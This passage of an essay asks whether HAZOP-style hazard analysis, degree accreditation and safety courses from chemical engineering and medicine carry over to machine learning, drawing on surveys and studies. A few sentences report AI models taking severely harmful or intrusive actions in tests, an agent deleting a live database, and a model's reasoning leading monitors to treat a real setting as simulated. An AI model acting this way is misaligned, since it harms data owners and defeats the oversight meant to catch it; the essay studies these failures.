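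Different organisations' lists of risks are more alike than their headings. The World Internet Conference uses five categories and Bengio and colleagues use three, but all eight risks in the table fit into the five. The differences are mostly in how the risks are grouped. For example, before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video claimed that a candidate had withdrawn. One scheme classes this as a threat to information integrity, and the other as malicious use. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had worked separately, because the World Internet Conference repeatedly cites Bengio and colleagues' report and several people contributed to both.

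ML is further behind chemistry in accepted ways of managing the dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that existing techniques reduce failures, but not enough for many high-stakes uses, and that most efforts to manage the risks are voluntary. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The claim that ML has few codified hazards is therefore mostly right, but plenty of dangers are documented, and the main shortage is of agreed limits and controls.

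A stable list is also not necessarily a good one. OSHA based its list of reactive chemicals on a 1975 guide, and it kept the list-based approach even after the Chemical Safety Board had shown how many accidents involved unlisted chemicals.

### A HAZOP of cooling water and of drifting data

Methods for finding hazards do not depend on a complete list of them, and HAZOP is a good test of how well such a method transfers. A team begins with one part of a plant and its design intent, which is what that part is supposed to do. Suppose a reaction gives off 60 kilowatts of heat, and water flowing around the reactor at 86 litres a minute carries all of it away, warming by 10°C. The team combines the variable "flow" with each guide word in turn.

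"Less flow" might result from a worn pump or a partly blocked pipe. If the flow halves and the water still warms by 10°C, it removes only 30 kilowatts, and the other 30 heat the reactor's contents. If the contents weigh 2,000 kilograms and each kilogram takes 2 kilojoules to warm by 1°C, their temperature rises by about 0.45°C a minute. A 10°C rise would take about 22 minutes, or less if the heat speeds up the reaction. The team can then ask whether an alarm would give the operators enough time, whether there is a second pump, and who will add anything that is missing.

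One example is a model that warns hospital staff which patients are likely to deteriorate. Its developers trained it on past patients, and new patients gradually come to differ from them, which engineers call drift. The variable here is how quickly the model's inputs drift from the training data.

| Guide word | Cooling water flow | Rate of input drift |
|---|---|---|
| No | The pump stops and the reactor overheats | The inputs stop changing because a broken data feed is repeating old readings |
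| More | The reactor gets too cold, and unreacted chemicals build up and may react all at once later | A new ward opens and the patients change faster than the developers can check the model |
| Less | A partly blocked pipe lets the temperature creep up | Each week's change is too small to set off an alarm, but the changes add up |
| Reverse | Water flows backwards and carries heat or contamination into the supply | An epidemic ends and patients resemble the old ones again, after the developers have retrained the model on the new ones |
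| As well as | Water also leaks into the reactor | Staff also change how they record diagnoses |
| Part of | Water reaches only part of the reactor wall | Only one group of patients changes, and the average hides it |
| Other than | Someone opens the wrong valve and sends in steam | The model receives children's readings, or readings in different units |

Each guide word suggests a plausible fault in the hospital system, and some of these faults are easy to overlook. An absence of drift, for example, could itself be caused by a fault. The later steps also carry over. The team looks for causes, traces the consequences, checks the safeguards and assigns someone to close any gaps. The federal standard's requirement for a team with practical experience makes sense here too, because a nurse may know about new equipment on a ward before the developers do.

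The standard's five-year review would be too slow for a model that its developers retrain every month. Its requirement that companies consider the effects on safety before they change a process is a better fit, since a hospital could treat each retraining as such a change.

Working out the consequences of drift is more difficult. The effect of a weaker water flow follows from physics, but the effect of drift depends on the particular model. Suppose the share of patients over 80 rises from 20 to 40 percent. If the model is wrong about 15 percent of these patients and 5 percent of younger ones, its overall error rate rises from 7 to 9 percent. If it is wrong about 7 percent of both groups, the error rate stays the same. A new treatment could also change what the readings mean, and then errors might increase without any drift in the inputs. The hospital has to measure the model's errors on current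 patients, and may have to wait to learn which warnings were correct.

The drift rate has no obvious design intent either. An engineer chose the flow of water and can say what range is safe, but nobody chooses how fast a hospital's patients will change. The team could review the model whenever the share of patients over 80 moves by five percentage points, but that limit would be a guess until data supported it. A guess may be an adequate start for a model with one defined job. A general-purpose chatbot has no defined range of inputs, as Dietterich pointed out, so a team would struggle to say what counted as "more" or "less" than intended.

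A HAZOP team can find faults without knowing how often they occur, and the federal standard requires only a qualitative evaluation of their effects. But the team needs failure rates to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. For a pump, engineers can use the records of similar pumps. An ML model's failure rate can vary enormously with its situation. Anthropic at first found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic later simulated a misconfigured exercise, the model from its most worrying incident was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. A hospital or a bank could not use any of these figures to predict how often its own model would fail.

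Safeguards for ML may also fail together with the model, because a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor in a way that a failing pump cannot mislead an alarm. Anthropic tested monitors that read this reasoning and found that they would have missed its most worrying incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated.

HAZOP might have been more useful for the test machines than for the models running on them. The machines had a clear design intent, which was to have no internet access. Using the guide word "more", a team would have asked how the machines might get more access than intended and how anyone would notice. The team might also have spotted a missing intent, since none of Anthropic's instructions said which systems the model was allowed to attack. This is easier to see in hindsight, but HAZOP teams routinely ask these questions.

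### Teaching a list and a method

A course should teach both the method and a stock of known failures, and spend most of its time on the method. Students need the known failures because guide words only prompt them to think. Students who have never heard of a frozen data feed or a badly chosen training target are unlikely to write either into the table.

The reactive chemical accidents support the same conclusion. Learning the official list would not have been enough, because more than half of the accidents involved chemicals the regulations did not cover. But a team that both analysed its process and searched the published literature could have found most of the hazards. ML students likewise need to make a habit of searching incident records, with some scepticism about duplicate entries and rising totals.

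The list can be short if it is dated and gives the type of evidence for each entry. It should include test environments with unintended internet access and agents with permission to change live data, because both have caused recorded harm and have known precautions. The coin experiment could represent failures seen mainly in laboratories. The list should also include loss of control, labelled as a forecast, with an explanation of what evidence would make it more or less likely.

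Lecturers will have to update the list of hazards often, but they can keep the main exercise for years. Students would take a system, write down what each part is meant to do, and look for ways it could do something else. If they could not say what a part is meant to do, they would report that as a problem to the system's designers.

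## How many machine learning practitioners a degree course can reach

A course on ML hazards, however good, reaches only the people who take it. Every American doctor has a medical degree, but anyone can build an ML system without a degree. How much this difference weakens the comparison with medicine depends on how many ML practitioners lack a degree, what the others studied, and whose work could do the most harm.

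### Degrees among developers and data scientists

Most people who write software for a living have a degree. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked about education in its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), and 45,655 professional developers gave their highest completed level. About 78 percent had at least a bachelor's degree and 3 percent had an associate degree, which usually takes two years. Another 17.5 percent had no degree, although most had attended university for a time. The shares with degrees do not seem to be falling. Ojstersek (2025), in *The State of Software Development in 2025*, compared the site's 2024 and 2025 surveys and found small increases for both bachelor's and master's degrees.

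Specialists in data and ML may have spent longer at university. Kaggle, a company that hosts ML competitions, surveyed 19,717 people worldwide in October 2019. Business Over Broadway's *Formal Education Attained and Nontraditional Education Pursued by Data Scientists* (2020) reports that 46 percent had a master's degree, 17 percent had a doctorate and about a quarter had a bachelor's, so nearly nine in ten had a degree. The survey is old, and its respondents were probably a mixed group, since only 14 percent of respondents in Kaggle's *State of ML & Data Science 2021* (2021) had the job title "data scientist".

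The figure was lower in *Data Scientists on Data Science*, a 2022 survey by Anaconda, which distributes data science software. Eighty percent of the 3,493 respondents, in 133 countries, had at least an undergraduate degree. The respondents included students, some of whom had presumably not graduated yet.

People have been entering the field with less university education than before, but still with degrees. *Data Science*, a survey report by the programming tools company JetBrains, describes postgraduate degrees in science and engineering as the traditional route. The share of people who entered with a bachelor's degree rose from 20 percent in 2015 to 31 percent in 2021.

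All these surveys rely on volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users are more likely to answer. Stack Overflow (2025) acknowledged the same problem with its 2025 survey, which had 49,009 usable responses. It is unclear which way this biases the figures on degrees. Self-taught programmers may use the site more because they need more help, but people who don't consider themselves programmers will rarely see the survey.

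ML practitioners are also hard to pick out. In 2024 only 1.7 percent of Stack Overflow's respondents called themselves data scientists or ML specialists, and another 0.9 percent called themselves AI developers. Yet *Stack Overflow Survey*, an OECD note on how the OECD uses the site's data, puts data scientists and ML experts at about 10 percent of respondents in surveys up to 2022. The question probably explains the difference, because in 2024 people could choose only the job they did most of the time. Neither figure includes a web developer who adds a chatbot to a shop's website, although that developer is deploying an ML system. If such developers count as practitioners, the education figures for all developers are the better guide.

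Job advertisements are less informative about degrees. The College Fix's *Universities report boom in AI courses, degrees amid surging employer demand* quotes Stephen Rowe of the Cato Institute, who cited research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The research found that the share or number of postings asking for at least one AI skill more than tripled over a decade. This shows demand for AI skills, but not where applicants learned them. Even an employer that drops its degree requirement may keep hiring graduates, since about four in five professional developers have a degree.

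### No degree, another degree, or no safety teaching

People who say that practitioners never take a relevant degree may mean that these practitioners have no degree, or that they studied something other than computing. Critics sometimes also count practitioners whose computing degree did not cover ML safety. Universities could respond differently to each group, so it helps to estimate the size of each one separately.

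Stack Overflow asks respondents for the level of their degree but not its subject. JetBrains asked about the subject in a 2024 survey of people learning computer science, just over half of whom had already done paid IT work. Forty-nine percent were studying or had studied computer science, and 16 percent software engineering. The rest came from other branches of engineering, mathematics, economics, the arts and many other fields.

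If professional developers with degrees chose their subjects in the same proportions, about 51 out of 100 developers would have a computing degree, 27 would have a degree in another subject and 22 would have no bachelor's degree. The estimate is rough, because it applies the subjects of one group to the degrees of another. But it is close to a separate result from Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, in which 49 percent of all respondents said that school was one of the ways they had learned to code. The figure was 62 percent among those aged 18 to 24 and 37 percent among those aged 45 to 54, so formal teaching seems to reach more of the younger developers.

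Someone with a computing degree has not necessarily studied ML safety. Muzny and colleagues found a compulsory ethics course in 38 percent of American AI majors. If the same share of computing degrees had required one, about 19 of the 51 developers would have taken it. That is a generous estimate of how many studied safety, since most working developers graduated before AI majors existed and an ethics course may not cover safety.

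Even so, the 32 developers with a computing degree and no ethics course outnumber the 22 without a bachelor's degree. Universities could reach people like the 32 by changing degrees they already teach. They could reach some of the 27 with other degrees through courses in other departments, and accredited engineering degrees must already cover public safety in design. Only the 22 are clearly beyond the reach of a bachelor's degree. The critics' premise is right about roughly half of developers, but more than half of those developers finished a degree.

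### From frontier laboratories to self-taught builders

An average for all developers hides large differences between the people who train models and those who use them in products.

Good figures are scarce for researchers at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. The best indirect evidence comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics. In 2024, 442 people with new AI doctorates from American and Canadian universities took jobs in industry, academia or government, and 288 of them went into industry. That same year, American universities awarded about 121,000 bachelor's degrees in AI-related software subjects. Not all of the 288 joined frontier laboratories, and those laboratories also hire people without doctorates. But if doctorates are a common way in, there are few students to teach each year.

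ML engineers in ordinary companies usually have degrees, but they may have studied too early, or in the wrong subject, to have learned about ML hazards. JetBrains found that many people in data and ML jobs had come from related fields and had to catch up through independent study or online courses. Many are also new to the work. According to *Data Science Is Full of Newbies*, most of the 2,675 employed data scientists in one Kaggle survey had less than three years of ML experience.

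A larger group is software developers who never train a model but send requests to one that another company runs. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), 81 percent of respondents to a question about language models had used OpenAI's GPT models in the past year. Many of them probably used a model only to help write code, which does not make them ML practitioners. Those who build a model into a product need to know what happens when it gives a wrong answer, and they are more likely to have a computer science degree than an AI degree. ABET's new criteria for AI degrees would therefore not reach most of them.

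The evidence is weakest for untrained people who build software with coding agents. Agents have spread among developers. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 31 percent of respondents used them in 2025 and that 59 percent did in a smaller survey in April 2026. Working alone may also have become more common. Stack Overflow (2026) found that 10.5 percent of respondents were the only person in their organisation, up from 3.9 percent a year earlier.

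Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) suggests that agents are allowing people to run companies by themselves. But the share of respondents who called themselves freelancers, contractors or self-employed was about the same as before, so the rise in people running companies alone may partly reflect who answered. The survey also probably misses many people who have never learned to program, since they have little reason to visit a site for programmers. Stanford HAI also reports that people are acquiring AI skills outside formal education, but in most countries general AI literacy has grown faster than engineering skills.

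A university course cannot reach most of these untrained builders, but it can teach the people who make their tools. For example, after its agent deleted a live database, one platform separated development databases from live ones, which protects even users who don't know that an agent could delete their data.

### Calculating the reach of a degree requirement

For an accreditation rule to reach practitioners, they must have a relevant degree, the degree must come from an accredited programme, and the programme must teach the material well. Multiplying the three shares gives the rule's reach:

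reach = share with a relevant degree × share of those from accredited programmes × share of those programmes that teach the content well

Each share applies only to the people left after the previous step. If half of practitioners have a relevant degree, 30 percent of those graduated from accredited programmes, and 80 percent of the programmes teach the content well, the rule reaches 12 percent of practitioners (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8). This calculation assumes that programmes are of similar size.

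| Scenario | Relevant degree | Accredited programme | Content taught well | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML, illustrative values | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 12% |
| ML, using survey estimates where they exist | 0.51 | 0.3 (assumed) | 0.38 (ethics course as a stand-in) | 6% |
| ML, if every computing programme were accredited | 0.51 | 1 | 0.8 (assumed) | 41% |
| Medicine, illustrative values | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |

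The estimate of 0.51 combines Stack Overflow's figure for degrees with JetBrains' figure for subjects. The 0.38 is the share of AI majors with a compulsory ethics course and does not measure the quality of the teaching. The share of developers who graduated from accredited computing programmes is an assumption, and if the true share were 0.6, the reach in the first two rows would double.

No AI degrees are accredited yet, because ABET has not reviewed any under its new criteria. These degrees also produce few graduates so far. Muzny and colleagues cite an earlier count, based on 2023 data, of 104 graduates with AI bachelor's degrees from American universities. That is probably too low, since Stanford HAI notes that very few universities use the official code for such degrees. The numbers are also growing fast. The College Fix reports that MIT's AI major grew from 37 students in 2022–23 to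 328 in 2025–26. For some years, though, a requirement for all computing degrees would reach far more people than one for AI degrees.

The values for medicine fit residency, where teaching patient safety is compulsory, better than they fit medical school. The value of 0.8 for teaching quality is a guess for both fields.

With these values, an ML rule would miss about half of practitioners because they lack a relevant degree, and 70 percent of the rest because their degrees are not accredited. Critics who stress self-taught practitioners may therefore be focusing on the smaller problem. Even with universal accreditation, the rule would reach at most the 51 percent of practitioners with a computing degree, which is still far below its reach in medicine.

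The formula also leaves out departments that teach safety without an accreditor requiring it. If 38 percent of all computing programmes, accredited or not, taught the content, the reach would be 0.51 × 0.38, or about 19 percent. That is three times the figure for the same teaching in accredited programmes alone.

These percentages describe a future workforce in which everybody studied under the rule. In 2024 about a third of Stack Overflow's respondents had been coding professionally for four years or less. A rule that would eventually reach 12 percent of practitioners would have reached only about 4 percent if it had applied to all of that third and nobody else. Medicine has the same delay, but doctors also complete a compulsory residency after the degree. Employer training and free courses could reach some older developers sooner. Most developers are at least willing to learn. Of those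 acquiring new skills in 2026, 79 percent wanted to improve their AI skills, though not necessarily in safety.

### Weighting practitioners by potential harm

A more basic objection is that headcount is the wrong measure. A researcher who trains a frontier model and a developer who adds a search tool to a shop's website each count as one practitioner, but the researcher's mistakes could do far more harm. If a few companies build the most dangerous systems and hire mostly from a few universities, teaching safety at those universities could matter more than a nationwide rule.

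The 2026 testing incidents give this argument some support, because a single contractor set up the exercises for Anthropic, Meta and Google. A few people with the right training and the authority to act on it might have prevented all the incidents.

Harm-weighted reach is the reach within each group multiplied by that group's share of the potential harm, summed over all groups. Suppose that frontier researchers are 1 percent of practitioners, that ten universities successfully teach ML safety to 80 percent of their students, and that researchers who trained elsewhere learn nothing about it. Suppose also that the reach among all other practitioners is the 12 percent from the first calculation.

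The result then depends on what share of frontier researchers came from those ten universities. Stanford HAI's figures suggest a low estimate. The ten American universities that awarded the most doctorates in AI-related software subjects in 2024 awarded 1,182 of about 6,030, or 20 percent. If laboratories recruited in proportion to those numbers, the course would reach 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percent, of their researchers. Laboratories may well recruit more heavily from these universities. If 75 percent of their researchers came from the ten, the course would reach 60 percent.

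| Frontier researchers' share of potential harm | Weighted reach if 20% trained at the ten universities | Weighted reach if 75% did |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, the same as their share of practitioners | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 14% | 36% |
| 90% | 16% | 55% |

The objection therefore depends on both of its assumptions. If frontier researchers accounted for 90 percent of the potential harm but laboratories recruited broadly, the weighted reach would be only 16 percent. If they accounted for the same share and laboratories recruited narrowly, ten universities could bring the weighted reach to 55 percent without any accreditation rule. Laboratories could easily show which case is closer to the truth by publishing where their technical staff studied.

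A concentrated workforce would also change which degrees matter. In 2024, 67 percent of master's graduates and 55 percent of doctoral graduates in AI-related software subjects at American universities were not US residents. Many of them presumably took their first degrees abroad, where an American rule on bachelor's degrees would have had little effect. A compulsory graduate course would be a better choice for people who went on to frontier laboratories.

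Nobody has measured what share of the potential harm comes from frontier laboratories, and any estimate depends partly on which hazards one takes most seriously. Someone worried mainly about catastrophic loss of control would attribute nearly all of it to the laboratories, while someone worried about discrimination would attribute more of it to other developers, because the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs did not require a frontier model.

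In medicine, headcount is a more reasonable measure. Most doctors treat their own patients, so training one doctor does little for another's patients, and safety teaching has to reach nearly every doctor. An ML company that sells the same model to thousands of customers can protect all of them by fixing a fault once. This makes the task easier in ML, at least for faults that the company can find before release. But the company cannot see that a hospital has opened a new ward and that its patients no longer resemble those in the training data, so someone at the hospital has to know to check.

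## Whether compulsory safety teaching changes what practitioners do

Practitioners can take a safety course without changing how they work. People who compare ML with medicine and chemical engineering tend to assume that safety teaching worked in those fields, and argue about whether ML could copy it. If the teaching did little to change how doctors and engineers work, ML has less reason to copy it, whatever institutions ML has.

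### Reaction, learning, behaviour and results

Researchers often judge training by the training specialist Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels. Reaction is what participants thought of the course. Learning is the knowledge, skills or attitudes they gained. Behaviour is what they do differently at work, and results are the effects on the organisation or the people it serves. *Nontechnical skills training in intensive care units*, the protocol for a review of hospital training, gives typical measures, from satisfaction ratings and test scores to teamwork on the ward and death rates.

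Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A student may enjoy a lecture on HAZOP, pass the exam and then join a company that never carries out a HAZOP, as was apparently the case at T2.

### Reviews of patient safety courses

Researchers have studied safety teaching more in medicine than in most other fields. In *Patient safety education for undergraduate medical students*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2011) searched for evaluations going back to 1980 and found seven, only one of which had a control group. In *The outcomes of recent patient safety education interventions for trainee physicians*, Kirkman, Sevdalis and colleagues (2015) found 26 more recent evaluations, covering students and trainee doctors. In *Patient safety education in undergraduate medical education through a global lens*, Aldardeir, Abdullah and Jones (2025) reviewed 28 studies of medical students. The reviews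 overlap slightly, so adding their counts would overstate the total.

| Review | Period covered | Studies | Measured behaviour | Measured benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 1980–2009 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Kirkman and colleagues | 2009–2014 | 26 | 16 | 0 |
| Aldardeir and colleagues | 2013–2023 | 28 | 6 | 0 |

The courses generally did well at the first two levels. Participants liked them, and most studies that tested knowledge found an improvement. Attitudes improved less consistently. For example, Oates, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Changing medical student attitudes to patient safety*, followed students at four Australian medical schools through eight two-hour sessions over two years. They found that attitudes improved on four of nine key items, and they still found a benefit a year after the teaching ended.

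The evidence on behaviour is weaker than the table suggests. Of the 16 studies that Kirkman and colleagues put in this category, only seven used records or other objective measures. The rest relied on what doctors said they had done or intended to do. Most of the six studies in the review by Aldardeir and colleagues, including the Australian study of attitudes, gave students the same questionnaire several times.

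Two studies of trainee doctors had contrasting results. In the larger, 1,169 junior doctors at 16 British institutions met every month to analyse safety incidents from their own work. Their average score on a knowledge test rose from 51 to 58 percent, and they reported more incidents over the next six months. They had probably become more willing to report, though more may also have been going wrong. In the smaller study, 33 Dutch doctors had better attitudes towards reporting incidents and firmer intentions to do it after a two-day course. Six months later their reporting had not significantly improved, although a modest change could easily go undetected in a group that small.

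Weak study designs make it hard to tell whether the courses caused the improvements that researchers found. Eighteen of the 26 studies compared the same people before and after a course, and only four of those had a control group. Junior doctors learn quickly on the job, so some would have improved anyway. The one randomised trial did not assess behaviour in the same way in both groups. Some hospitals made other changes at the same time. One reorganised its clinical services, and another offered trainees a retirement contribution worth 1.5 percent of their salary as part of a campaign to get incidents reported.

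None of the 26 studies that Kirkman and colleagues reviewed tested whether patients benefited. Their abstract states only that no study demonstrated a benefit to patients, which could be misread to mean that researchers had looked for one and failed to find it. Outside these reviews there are a few signs of benefit, notably from training in how to hand a patient over to the next team, but hospitals combined that training with direct observation and feedback.

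Simulated emergencies let participants practise what they will have to do, so they may be more likely than lectures to change behaviour. *Simulation-Based Training for Nursing Students to Improve Patient Safety* (2026) reports gains in communication, teamwork and the safe handling of medicines. But of the 13 studies in *Simulation-based team training in time-critical clinical presentations in emergency medicine*, only two measured behaviour at work and none measured patient outcomes.

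Almost all this research evaluates particular courses, not rules that make every school teach the subject. Such rules seem to have prompted some of the teaching, since nine of the 17 American studies in the 2015 review cited educational standards as a reason for the course. But that review ended three years before the ACGME's 2017 requirements took effect, and the 2025 review covered only medical students, so neither can show what compulsory teaching in residency achieved.

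A better comparison was possible in medicine because schools adopted formal patient safety curricula at different times. Aldardeir and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of North American medical schools with such a curriculum rose from 12 percent in 2006 to about 46 percent in 2012. Researchers could have compared graduates of early and late adopters, though they would have had to allow for other differences between the schools.

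### When senior staff break the rule

New doctors may join hospitals where colleagues work differently from how they were taught. The commentary *Transforming Medical Education to Make Patient Safety Part of the Genome* describes an apparent gap between what undergraduates learn about safety and what happens in the clinic.

Hand washing is a good test, because the rule is simple and hospital staff presumably know it. For *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene*, Lankford, Zembower and colleagues (2003) watched staff at a Chicago hospital before and after it moved to a new building, and recorded 721 occasions that called for hand washing, such as after touching a patient. When a higher-ranking colleague in the room had not washed their hands, staff washed theirs on only 12 of 89 occasions (13 percent), compared with 39 percent of all other occasions.

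A senior colleague who did wash their hands had no matching good effect on others in the room, who washed about as often as people who had entered alone. More sinks did not help either. The handwashing rate fell from 53 percent in the old building to 23 percent in the new one, which had a sink in every patient's room.

The study was observational, so it cannot prove that junior staff were copying their seniors. An emergency, for example, might lead everyone in the room to skip washing. The observers also did not record who people were, and may have counted some of them several times. Still, the difference was large, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for the building and the kind of contact staff had with the patient.

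Staff also washed their hands more often after an occasion that called for it (36 percent) than before one (less than 9 percent). Washing beforehand protects the patient, while washing afterwards also protects the staff member. Lankford and colleagues suggest that staff washed more afterwards because they feared for their own health. If so, this supports the idea that people take more care when they bear the harm themselves, which ML developers seldom do.

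Rank can also discourage people from raising concerns, as a survey at an Austrian teaching hospital suggests. *Speaking up culture of medical students within an academic teaching hospital* reports that 67 percent of students had had a specific worry about patient safety in the previous four weeks, but 56 percent said they had not spoken up. Students further into their training were more likely to stay silent. They also noticed more problems, so they had more chances to do so, but experience on the wards had not made them readier to object.

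A graduate who joins an ML team could face the same pressure if the team leader releases models without checking them. Safety teaching for new graduates may therefore achieve little unless their managers accept the methods they were taught.

### Chemical engineers since 2011

The evidence on chemical engineering is mostly about what departments teach. The surveys Ford and colleagues compiled show that teaching on process safety grew after ABET's 2011 rule, but they did not test graduates or follow them into work. Students' marks at Davis show that they can learn to do a simple HAZOP, but not whether the teaching changes their behaviour.

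Some teachers doubt that students can get much further at university. When Ford and colleagues asked about the difficulties of teaching process safety, one replied that students practise HAZOP but lack the industrial experience to fully understand causes and effects. Given the guide word "reverse", students often could not think of any way for flow in a pipe to go backwards. Another doubted that a university could teach students to run a plant safely without a credible plant to practise on. The question was about difficulties, so these replies are not a fair sample of opinion, but they do describe a skill that a written exam could miss.

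The Institution of Chemical Engineers, a professional body based in Britain, makes a similar distinction. In *Assuring competence in process safety for chemical engineers*, Conlin and Nicholls (2024) define competence as the ability to apply skills and knowledge in a job to an established standard. Their project looked for ways to demonstrate competence, not just assess training. By this definition, a new graduate cannot yet have shown competence, however good the degree. They recommend practical training for students at an industrial site and a framework of standards covering an engineer's whole career.

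Accident rates would be the most convincing evidence, but serious accidents are so rare that the rates are a poor way to detect the effect of a degree requirement. The Chemical Safety Board counted 167 reactive incidents between 1980 and mid-2001, an average of about 7.8 a year. Suppose that a third of the engineers in relevant jobs had studied under the 2011 rule, and that their education prevented a fifth of the accidents that would otherwise have happened in their plants. The average would fall by about 7 percent, to 7.2 a year.

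Chance alone would often move the yearly count of accidents up or down by two or three. If accidents happen independently, researchers would need more than 400 years of records before the rule, and as many after it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall at the usual level of statistical significance. Even if every engineer had studied under the rule and accidents fell by a fifth, researchers would need about 45 years of records before the rule and another 45 after it.

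Longer records would also be hard to interpret, because over several decades companies replace equipment, close old plants and change what they make, while regulators revise the rules. Accidents also usually have several causes, many of them outside a recent graduate's control. Neither a fall in accidents after 2011 nor a flat rate would therefore show whether the degree requirement had worked.

Researchers could learn more by giving the same flawed plant design to engineers who had studied process safety and to others with similar experience who had not, and counting the dangers each group found. This would measure skill rather than behaviour at work, but it might need only a few hundred engineers.

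### Experiments on developers' decisions

Computing has fewer safety requirements than medicine or chemical engineering, but it has some better experiments. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) found no sign that the code influenced decisions. The researchers told some participants to consider the code, then asked everyone how they would respond to 11 short scenarios.

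The experiment tested a much weaker treatment than a course. Participants read a document once, without discussing it, practising with it or getting feedback. They also only said what they would do, and people may act less ethically under a deadline than they say they would. The result is a good reason not to rely on handing students a code of ethics, but it leaves open whether a term of teaching would work better.

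Knowing about real cases might change what practitioners do. In the same data, participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software research for practitioners. The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may care more about ethics to begin with. If the finding held up in a proper trial, it would support showing students accident videos, as many chemical engineering teachers do. In 2023, 89 percent of departments with a required process safety course used the Chemical Safety Board's videos.

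In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 AI engineers to write algorithms that predicted people's mathematics scores, and randomly assigned the engineers to different conditions. Some received representative training data, while others received a biased sample of people who fitted common expectations about who is good at mathematics. Other conditions varied the engineers' incentives, awareness of ethical problems and technical knowledge of AI ethics. The researchers judged the engineers' work by comparing 8.2 million predictions with the real scores of about 20,000 people.

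Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. This suggests that a course should teach developers to question their data as well as their own prejudices, but most of the health AI programmes that Giancotti and colleagues examined did not cover where data come from. The experiment assigned treatments at random and measured the finished algorithms, so its results did not depend on participants' accounts of their own behaviour.

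Teaching can change behaviour without improving it. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business managers to read different short arguments about AI and fairness. Managers who read that algorithmic bias was inescapable tended to abandon the AI system and have people review cases by hand, even when the AI would have reduced racial and gender disparities. Arguments that compared AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. An ML safety course that only made students more suspicious of ML could likewise lead them to reject a system that was safer than the alternative.

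Real choices, such as which employer to work for, would be better evidence than answers to invented scenarios. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) examines how computing students in Canada and the United States weigh their ethical beliefs when they look for jobs.

### An ML safety course in Japan

Evaluations of ML safety teaching itself are at an early stage. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week course, mainly for graduate students, that 35 students took in 2024 at a science and engineering university in Japan. The class met once a week for three and a half hours and covered the basics of ML, then generative models, and then alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

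The course had no programming exercises. Students worked in groups of five or six. Halfway through the course, each group presented a real kind of failure, such as a model inventing facts, and a plan for testing how serious it was. For the final project, they had to identify a risk and the people it might harm, propose tests, say what would count as success and justify a remedy. These steps are close to the routine safety engineers follow.

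Nineteen students answered a voluntary end-of-course survey. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety, and the same number were satisfied with the course. Two said they had not achieved the aim at all. Some wanted to see failures demonstrated or to write code themselves. One group later turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper.

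Because 16 students did not answer, the success rate could be anywhere from 46 percent, if none of them had achieved the aim, to 91 percent, if all of them had. The survey also measured only the students' own opinion of their learning. The study had no control group and no test at the start, and Tan and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the gains to the course. They still call the design effective elsewhere in the paper, which goes further than their evidence allows.

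The students had also chosen the course. A compulsory course would include people with no interest in safety. They might learn less, or they might learn more because they knew less to begin with. The results show that a university can run such a course without laboratories and that most of the students who replied liked it. Tan and colleagues plan to add tests before and after the next course and to mark the project reports against set criteria, which would give better evidence of how much students learn.

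### A trial of ML safety teaching

The studies in the three fields differ in what they compared and what they measured, and few are strong on both.

| Evidence | Comparison | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Patient safety courses | Mostly the same people before and after | Opinions, attitudes and knowledge, with some behaviour |
| Lankford and colleagues | Staff with and without a senior colleague who had not washed | Behaviour at work |
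| Ford and colleagues | Departments in different years | What departments taught |
| McNamara and colleagues | People who did and did not review a code | Stated decisions |
| *Biased Programmers?* | Engineers assigned at random | The algorithms they built |
| Tan and colleagues | None | Students' opinions |

Where the studies can be compared, they suggest that courses improve knowledge more reliably than behavior. The Dutch doctors intended to report more incidents but did not, and the Chicago staff did not follow a rule they must have known. Very few studies have used a design that could detect the effects of safety teaching, so these results do not show that it fails.

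A trial for ML could start from the experiment on biased programmers. Researchers would randomly assign students in a required computing course to a module on finding hazards or to a module of the same length on another ML topic. Using a required course would include students who would never choose to study safety, and giving both groups equal teaching time would rule out extra teaching as the cause of any difference. A university that already puts short modules into its computing courses, as Harvard does with Embedded EthiCS, could run the trial without designing a new degree.

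Some weeks later, the researchers would give every student the same ML system to prepare for release. They would have planted faults in it, such as a frozen data feed, a badly chosen training target and an agent with permission to delete live data. Markers would count the faults each student found and fixed, without knowing which module the student had taken. They would also count the harmless features each student removed or blocked, because alarm can also do damage, as the managers who abandoned a fairer AI system showed.

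The trial would be manageable in size. If 40 percent of students would find a particular fault without the module and 55 percent would find it with the module, about 170 students in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The total would be smaller than the 400 engineers in the earlier experiment. If universities had to assign whole classes instead of individuals, they would need more students, because students in the same class tend to resemble one another. With 30 students in each class and a modest 5 percent of the variation lying between classes, the trial would need about 14 classes in each group.

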